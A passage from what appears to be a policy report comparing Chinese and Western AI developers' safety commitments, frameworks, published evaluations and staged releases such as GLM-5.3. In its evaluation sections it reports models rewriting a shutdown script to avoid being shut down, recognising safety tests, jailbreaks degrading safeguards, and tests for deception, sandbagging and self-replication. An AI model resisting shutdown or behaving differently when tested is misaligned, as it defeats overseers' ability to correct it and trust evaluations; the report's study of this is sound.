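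This fits Acharya's idea of localization well for testing and transparency, where the drafters kept the practice and adapted it to the products and risks that concern Chinese officials and companies. It fits less well for conditional release. A promise to withhold a dangerous model is the core of the Seoul commitments, but in the AIIA text, Chinese companies make no version of that promise about their own models. Chinese institutions don't object to the idea in general. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that the founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks.

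### Who signed

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories at Seoul. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese startups, appeared on the list when the British government updated it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Both had signed the domestic AIIA commitments six weeks earlier. The timing suggests that reputation played a part.

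All three also belong to the first group of AIIA signatories. The full list is:

- **Large technology groups:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine), Huawei and Tencent.
- **Newer developers of large models:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu.
- **Older AI and software companies:** 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.
- **State telecommunications companies:** China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

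Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed the Seoul commitments by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of the American nonprofit's assessment of AI companies. Moonshot and StepFun are missing from both lists. Moonshot's absence matters most because its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Moonshot has become a critical adopter, but it was only beginning to become known when companies were signing these texts.

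### The later Chinese rounds

CAICT asked the signatories to submit details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it led the launch of a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", which the drafters didn't define. They also removed a reference to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation and sharing good practice.

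In the English version of the July text, the signatories recognise that self-discipline is critical for gaining "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version refers only to the trust of society. Whoever prepared the English version evidently had foreign readers in mind.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek joined this second round. AI Frontiers wrote that it was conspicuously absent. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a website on which five new signatories joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The July text names no companies and presents the members of CnAISDA as launching it. DeepSeek may therefore have let its 2024 signature stand without making a new promise, which would be weak evidence that it has backed away. The five newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecommunications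 equipment maker ZTE. They increased the number of signatories by almost a third, but none of them is a leading developer of large models.

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says the AIIA led that effort before the agent software OpenClaw became popular in China and prompted a series of official warnings. The alliance afterwards began collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests. The Chinese agent commitments cover a particular type of product, and the Seoul commitments include nothing comparable.

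Nobody can penalise a company for breaking any of these promises, but CAICT does follow up, and it has some leverage because it is an institute under the industry ministry. Singer notes that an earlier AIIA pledge laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a signatory has reason to treat the commitments as a preview of regulation. In July 2025 the alliance and CAICT published short summaries of 43 practices that companies used to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. CAICT has also tended to publish its own test results without naming the companies, so the public does not know who is complying, though CAICT may know fairly well.

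The Seoul commitments have no equivalent of CAICT. Their main safeguard is that each signatory has to publish a framework, which anyone can then read and criticise.

### The frameworks that followed Seoul

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies in December 2025. Nine are American or American-owned: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), G42 (the United Arab Emirates) and Naver (South Korea). All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, another eight signatories had not published a safety policy, including all three Chinese companies, IBM, Samsung and France's Mistral, Europe's best-known independent developer.

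All three Chinese signatories were among those eight, which could be a coincidence. If nationality made no difference to who published, this would happen about 5 percent of the time. That suggests nationality may have mattered, but three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion.

METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automating AI research. Eleven described how the developer would prevent theft of model weights, and eight gave conditions for halting development, a more demanding promise than delaying a release. Only seven committed the developer to tests designed to bring out everything a model can do. A threshold is of little use if weak testing makes a model look safer than it is.

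Frameworks with similar headings can set different rules. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already published weights that give a novice the same help, OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is unaffected, but Meta could argue that its own model no longer adds anything unique. Western companies have also adapted this norm to their own circumstances. Cohere, like many of the Chinese signatories, sells mainly to businesses. Its framework is mostly about other risks, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and its emphasis on harms from everyday use is closer to the AIIA commitments than to Anthropic's policy.

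In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the same 12 documents commit their publishers to do. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each document against 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

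The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on saying how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Many of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often left unclear who would decide. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

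The study scored only written promises, so companies got no credit for doing more than they wrote down and lost no points for ignoring their own policies. The benchmark is also demanding, since nuclear operators and airlines had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI.

They avoid this problem in their most useful calculation, which compares the companies with one another. A company that matched the best score among the 12 on every criterion would earn 54 percent overall, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75 percent and the median company earned 20 percent. Copying those practices, such as giving a senior executive responsibility for risk, would require no scientific breakthrough, and at least one competitor has already written each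 of them down.

If companies had been studying one another's frameworks and adopting whatever worked best, the median should be much closer to 54. The practice of having a framework spread, along with its general outline, but the stronger commitments mostly stayed with the companies that wrote them. Emulation would produce this pattern, and so would concern for reputation, if publishing any framework was enough to satisfy the audience at the Paris summit. The pattern fits learning poorly, although companies may have considered a rival's stricter promise and decided that the burden outweighed the benefit.

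### A Chinese framework from a state-backed laboratory

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute outside the large technology companies, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. Concordia AI, which helped write it, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe AI risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception by models, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The American frameworks cover similar risks, but most of their lists are shorter.

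The framework sorts models into three zones based on where a model will run, who might cause harm with it, and what capabilities would make the harm possible. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning and calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing a red line calls for suspending development, deployment or both until the risk falls. Seoul signatories accepted this condition for suspension, but AIIA signatories did not. In the framework, Chinese researchers apply it to both Chinese and foreign developers.

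The scheme also has local roots. In 2024 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, and suggested yellow and red lines. A senior official at China's main economic planning agency praised the law at the 2025 Shanghai conference. The scheme therefore keeps the central rule of the American structure but combines it with a Chinese idea that has official support, which makes it a better example of localization than the AIIA text.

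Shanghai AI Lab had reasons to publish its framework that a company would lack. It is a founding member of CnAISDA, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and a detailed framework gives it something to discuss with them. Its standing also depends more on research and official support than on selling a chatbot. The framework constrains the lab little, because it "serves as a guideline" for developers in general. If DeepSeek published the same rules, it would have to say which results would stop it from releasing weights, and its users and competitors would hold it to that commitment. Any Chinese company that did this would also be the first, so its domestic rivals would not be bound by the same constraint.

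Z.ai has given a different reason for not publishing its safety plan. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), the company reported that it had an internal plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area. It preferred not to release the plan because its models had not yet reached that level. This argument is odd because a safety plan is most useful before the danger arrives, which is why the twelve companies on METR's list published theirs in advance.

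Trackers disagree about whether Z.ai has since published a safety framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's table on the Seoul commitments appeared to record the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list, which is the most detailed, included no Chinese company a month later, and AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul pledges. The institute based some of its entries on what companies told it, which may explain the difference, or it may accept a broader range of documents as a framework. The institute's next assessment, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), credits only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks. Z.ai is the only Chinese company that any of these trackers has credited with a framework.

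### How far the norm has spread

METR acted as the norm entrepreneur for safety frameworks, proposing the idea in 2023 before any company had published one. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies then promised to adopt what had been the practice of a few American laboratories. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. This rapid adoption, clustered around a summit and encouraged by governments, looks like the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. But the norm is not yet internalized. Companies still argue about what a framework should contain and have softened some of their promises. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have also started to require frameworks, which they would not need to do if everyone took frameworks for granted.

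In China the same norm is still emerging. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI are acting as norm entrepreneurs, but no large Chinese company has clearly followed them. A looser norm, that a responsible AI company should sign a public safety commitment, has spread much further, and most of China's leading developers had signed one by the end of 2024. A year later, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had frameworks, well past the usual one-third tipping point. As in the example of the two blocs, however, adoption on one side did not set off a wave of adoption on the other.

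Critics could call all of this decoupling, and the charge mostly holds for the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, but by the end of that year outside trackers could find at most one such framework. The same is true of Mistral, IBM and Samsung. A shortage of specialists may excuse a small startup like 01.AI, but it is a poor excuse for a company as large as Samsung.

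The AIIA commitments are harder to break, so it is harder to accuse a developer of breaking them. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that nine leading Chinese developers published safety results for 31 of 857 model releases. But the AIIA signatories among them had promised to run tests, not to publish the results, and many of the releases predate the commitments. A signatory that tests its models in private and mentions some general risks in its terms of service has arguably kept its commitments.

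Vague wording protects Western companies in the same way. A developer that "may consider" pausing has kept its word whether it pauses or not. Stelling and colleagues therefore see the current frameworks as more useful to companies working out their own procedures than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. A Seoul signatory has at least had to publish its procedures, so it can't lower a threshold without someone comparing the two versions.

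## Do they run and publish the same safety tests?

Chinese and Western developers have promised to test their models before release, and the published tests cover many of the same dangers, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. Leading Western developers usually test their own models and report the results in a system card on release day. In China, research institutes and other outsiders produce most of the detailed published tests, which often appear after the model is already in use.

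### What developers publish with a model

SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases. China Economic Review reports that only nine of the 31 had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result that the firm could match to a specific model.

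These figures probably make Chinese developers look worse than a count of their leading models would. SemiAnalysis counted releases from 2021, two years before any company had a safety framework, and the nine companies' 857 releases must include many minor models. It also counted only Chinese companies, so its figures don't show how Google or Meta would do under the same method. Western developers are also becoming less open in some respects. Fudan University (2026), drawing on that year's AI Index, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 while major developers revealed less about their training data and model size.

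The table below compares Meta's Muse Spark Open, a Western open-weight model, with recent models from four Chinese developers. Much of the evidence on the Chinese models comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned. The Alibaba row uses tests by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, as summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

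| Model | Tester | Risks tested | Results | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Meta | The most severe risks in Meta's own framework | Within Meta's thresholds | Extra safety training; advice to add guardrails |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control | Less dangerous than the leading open and closed models in all five areas | Weak against determined attackers; better with guardrails |
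| Alibaba, nine Qwen coding models | CAICT | Faulty code, false output, malicious code | Most of the 15 models in the round rated medium risk | Models in the round refused under 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Concordia AI, as a comparison | The same five areas as DeepSeek's model | Better than DeepSeek's model at avoiding harmful persuasion | Staged release |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Concordia AI, as a comparison; British and American government institutes | The same five areas in Concordia AI's tests | Better than DeepSeek's model at avoiding harmful persuasion | Hosted service first, weights about ten days later |

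Meta's entry is the only one based on a developer's own tests, and on release day it was one of the least informative because Meta had not yet published the full report. Other Western companies do more. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme (pursue hidden goals).

DeepSeek published much less than Meta at launch. When V4 Pro 0813 came out on 13 August 2026, the company's website briefly carried a note describing "significantly improved agentic capabilities", according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). The technical report for the original V4 was far longer. But the limitations listed in *DeepSeek V4*, an online guide to that report, include a complicated architecture and weaker results than closed models on some agent benchmarks. These matter to customers choosing a model, but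 they are unrelated to whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### The evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned

A paid evaluator has a reason to please the client. The Future of Life Institute complained in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), an assessment of AI companies, that external reviews were "far from independent". DeepSeek's contract with Concordia AI partly addressed this problem. The two agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results.

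The evaluators compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the model could help a person find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.

The results for safeguards were more worrying. Adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps changing the request until the model complies, cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. When the model had a chance to avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

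So the same model can be fairly safe or fairly unsafe depending on who runs it, and an attacker who downloads the weights won't add guardrails.

Concordia AI tested the model through an API, without access to its inner workings. That method can't show how the model behaves after someone retrains it to stop refusing, which is the danger that Bengio and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to test for. Concordia AI published its findings on 26 November, 15 weeks after the model's release, so anyone who adopted the model in August didn't have them.

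Outsiders can test an open-weight model without a contract. The US government's CAISI (2026) evaluated the original V4 Pro in April and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, and independent researchers then did one. Such testing is a benefit of publishing weights, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release, because weights can't be recalled once they are published.

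### Shanghai AI Lab's risk report

The closest Chinese equivalent to the dangerous-capability tests in a Western system card comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that was mostly testing other organisations' models. In July 2025, soon after publishing its framework of green, yellow and red zones, the lab applied it to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight of the models were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The other ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

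| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and whether the model refuses to share it | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
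| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in a test | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's objective while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without human supervision | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
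| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model reached a red line. The laboratory was least sure about biology and chemistry, where it said further assessment would require detailed threat modelling. It also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

The methods overlap a good deal with British and American ones. Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, open-source testing software built by the UK AI Security Institute, alongside another platform for standard benchmarks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the British institute's tests, which include chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, and skills that would let a model act on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American developers, focuses on nearly the same three areas but adds radiological and nuclear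 weapons. Shanghai AI Lab covers all three areas, without the nuclear part, and gives more space to persuasion and to groups of AI agents.

Although they used similar methods, Shanghai AI Lab reported more reassuring results on cyberattacks than the British institute did. The British institute found that in 2025 models began completing expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require ten years of human experience. The choice of models may partly explain the difference. Shanghai AI Lab tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the stronger Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already available. Its statement that all recent frontier models were in the green and yellow zones is therefore broader than its sample supports.

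The laboratory has since worked with two other Chinese institutions to build PACEbench, a more realistic cyberattack test with several connected computers and working defences. AI Safety in China reports that the seven models tested on it could exploit some simple flaws, but none got past defences such as a web firewall. A second edition of the risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds ways to reduce the risks as well as measure them.

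All 18 models in the 2025 report were already public when the laboratory tested them. The report shows that Chinese researchers can run this kind of test and are willing to publish unfavorable results about Chinese models. It does not show whether Alibaba or DeepSeek ran similar tests before release.

### CAICT's ratings

CAICT tested some of the same companies' products that summer, with less reassuring results. It rated 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. One received the best rating, "controllable risk", while three were rated low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

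The full results appeared in November 2025. Non-experts got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time.

CAICT found high risks while Shanghai AI Lab found no model past the yellow line for cyberattacks because they tested different things. CAICT mainly tested whether a model would write harmful code on request, while Shanghai AI Lab tested whether a model could break into a system by itself. A model can comply with harmful requests and still lack the skill to break in by itself. As models become more skilled, failures to refuse like those CAICT found become more dangerous.

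CAICT does not usually name the models it tests. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, found that the November report anonymised most results. The report describes a "domestic reasoning large model" from 2025 whose rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it, but people choosing between Chinese reasoning models cannot tell from the report which one it was.

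The most likely reason for the anonymity is how CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance recruit companies. In the 2026 round, companies were to register their models, go through tests in June and July, and receive certificates. A company that expected a bad result to make headlines could decline to take part. CAICT risks less by naming open models, because anyone can download and test them. Besides the coding models, it named DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group that found sensitive content in 6 percent of the model's reasoning.

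Anonymity probably attracts more participants to CAICT's tests and may make them more candid. But it also removes most of the pressure that a bad rating could put on a company, unless officials apply that pressure in private.

CAICT wrote in the November report, which AI Safety in China summarises, that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

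Chinese official testing is moving closer to the Western list of dangers while keeping its own. The institute's early rounds included categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the results it published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Concordia AI reported that in February 2026 the institute released a much larger second version of its benchmark, which includes frontier risks. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described another state-led benchmark, which covers risks including data leaks and hallucination.

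### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

A single evaluation can't show whether models are getting safer. In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which runs the same benchmarks on models from 15 leading developers around the world. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. For each area it scores how capable a model is of causing harm and how well its safeguards work, then combines the two into a risk index. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore get a lower risk score than a less capable model that complies with harmful requests.

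In the platform's first report, the highest risk index on record had risen over the past year in every area, by 17 percent for chemical risks and by 50 percent for loss of control. A developer's nationality did not reliably predict its models' results. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, cyberattack, biological and chemical risks rose and then fell. Grok, from the American company xAI, had the sharpest increase in loss-of-control risk.

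Few models had good safeguards against biological misuse. Only 15 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, while 35 percent refused less than one-fifth. Weak safeguards therefore can't be a problem only with Chinese models.

The trends then diverged. AI Safety in China (2026) reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for a nerve agent and check whether the training worked, but they have no equally direct way to stop a model from resisting shutdown, and the tests for that are less reliable. In August, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so comparing that increase with the 2025 percentages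 would be unwise.

Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes all these numbers harder to trust. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would for a real user. In June 2026 the laboratory Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise tests (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026). According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026), Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. Concordia AI also found that DeepSeek's newer model often recognised tests, including the shutdown test, so its real rate of resistance to shutdown could differ from the 40 percent Concordia AI measured.

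### Do Chinese developers test more than they publish?

Defenders of Chinese developers rightly reply that a developer may test a model without publishing a report, and there is good evidence that some private testing happens. Chinese companies have to pass content-security assessments before offering a chatbot to the public. The AIIA signatories promised to test before each release, and CAICT has tested some developers and anonymised the results. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 when the model's paper went through peer review. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version, an improvement that would be hard to make without measuring safety in some way.

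A company that doesn't answer a safety survey may still publish safety results. In July 2026, DeepSeek was one of four companies that had not answered a Future of Life Institute survey about their safety practices, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The other three were Alibaba, xAI and Mistral, so the non-respondents were not all Chinese. Four months later, DeepSeek's commissioned evaluation came out, with unflattering results included.

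The reply is much weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations. A company can test a chatbot thoroughly for political content, pornography and false statements and learn nothing about whether it helps with pathogens. CAICT itself says that Chinese testing leans towards compliance. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. ChinAI quotes Zhang as saying that they rely mainly on researchers' "ethical conduct" and "timely reporting to the government".

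CAICT's results also count against the idea that companies were testing rigorously in private. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had red-teamed their coding models for misuse, they would presumably have noticed that novices could get working attack code about a third of the time. Either they did not test carefully, or they found the problem and released the models anyway, in which case having tested privately is a weak defence.

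China has plenty of people who know how to run these tests, but most of the leading research groups don't work for the companies that release the models, which may be part of the problem. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Of the 28 main research groups, 20 were at universities.

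The companies seem to differ. DeepSeek has shown that it will pay for a serious test, but there is little public evidence that Alibaba or Moonshot test their models for dangerous capabilities before release.

The more developers publish their safety test results, the more a developer's silence suggests that it didn't test. Suppose a developer is as likely as not to have run a proper test, and only those that did can publish results. If 90 percent of developers that test keep the results private, silence lowers the probability that a given developer tested from 50 percent to only 47 percent. If 10 percent keep them private, silence lowers it to 9 percent. A Chinese developer that publishes nothing today looks much like other Chinese developers. Once most of them publish, silence will look like an admission of not having tested, which gives the rest a reason to start publishing.

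Publishing test results also lets other researchers check whether the tester tried hard enough, and whether the model had seen the questions in training or detected that it was being tested. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can use the results to find out which guardrails it needs to add. Rival developers can learn from them too, so secrecy removes one of the main ways in which a testing norm could spread on its merits. Developers have a reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a successful jailbreak would show others how to repeat it. They can leave out those details and still report which risks they tested, how the model did, and whether the results came before or after the decision to release it.

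## When have developers held a model back, and did rivals follow?

OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic in April 2026 and Z.ai in August 2026 each announced a model and said it was too risky to release in the usual way. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, and Anthropic gave its model only to selected organisations. Z.ai published the weights within two weeks, and it is still unclear how it used that time. Z.ai is the only Chinese company among them, so its decision is the best available test of whether this norm has spread to Chinese developers.

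### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a passage coherently for several paragraphs, which was new at the time. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, about a five-hundredth as many as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth that size and withheld the larger ones and the training data. Its announcement cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news stories, impersonation and spam.

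OpenAI released the rest in steps: a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the risks. In a Cornell University study, people rated text from the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and text from the next-largest version 6.72, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

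Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get press coverage. They also complained that academics couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. Critics also argued that withholding the model would achieve little because others could build their own. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, built and published a close copy using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI continued to withhold its own model for more than two months after anyone could download theirs.

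Other developers took up the idea unevenly. Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, all at once in September 2019. Google announced its chatbot Meena in January 2020 but did not release it, saying it was still weighing the risks and benefits. OpenAI soon abandoned staged release of weights. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 through an API, and it never published the weights. GPT-2 made misuse a respectable reason for holding a model back, but the leading Western developers came to keep their weights private permanently instead of releasing them in stages. Keeping weights private also suits a company that sells access.

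### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a more concrete danger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish by itself. They explain that the company expected other developers' models to acquire the same ability, so it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

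A head start ends when rivals catch up, so this argument does not by itself justify a permanent restriction. Anthropic has nevertheless continued to restrict the later Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describe it as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic can sell the guarded version while restricting the unguarded one because it keeps the weights to itself.

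OpenAI now has an arrangement similar to Anthropic's. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but the US government was also asking developers to limit releases that summer.

In China, the first visible response was to claim the same capability. The cybersecurity company 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, Baptista and Chen report. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month and put the weights online within days.

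### GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it presented the model as both a rival to Mythos and a reason for caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. It was weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78.0 percent. But GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench two months earlier.

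Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Selected partners would get the model first, and only verified users would get its most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were published, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

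Ordinary customers were using GLM-5.3 before Z.ai had finished the evaluations it gave as the reason for waiting. Z.ai said in its launch post that security partners would "first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings" and that broader access would follow. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes that post but also reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, which started at $18 a month, had the model on launch day. They may have had a filtered version while the partners tested the sensitive functions.

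Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, or on 25 August according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. The delay therefore lasted 11 to 14 days.

The licence also requires any company that sells access to AI models, and whose group has revenue of more than $10 billion a year, to pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement is poorly targeted as a safety measure, because it applies to the largest cloud companies, which have their own security teams, and not to a criminal with a rented server. It makes more sense as a bargaining tool against companies that could undercut Z.ai's own service.

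### What Z.ai did during the delay

Z.ai's documents describe its plans but don't show whether it carried them out. On launch day, the company said it had already trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, added systems to screen risky requests, and begun monitoring the model's work. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and Z.ai has not said whether it did more of that training before publishing them.

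*GLM-5.3* (2026), the model card that accompanies the weights, contains no safety results and does not mention the delay. It gives scores on 16 benchmarks, and its footnotes explain how testers ran many of them, including the sampling settings. The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, and a footnote dates another score to that day. If Z.ai changed the model in the meantime, it either did not rerun these tests or did not publish the new scores.

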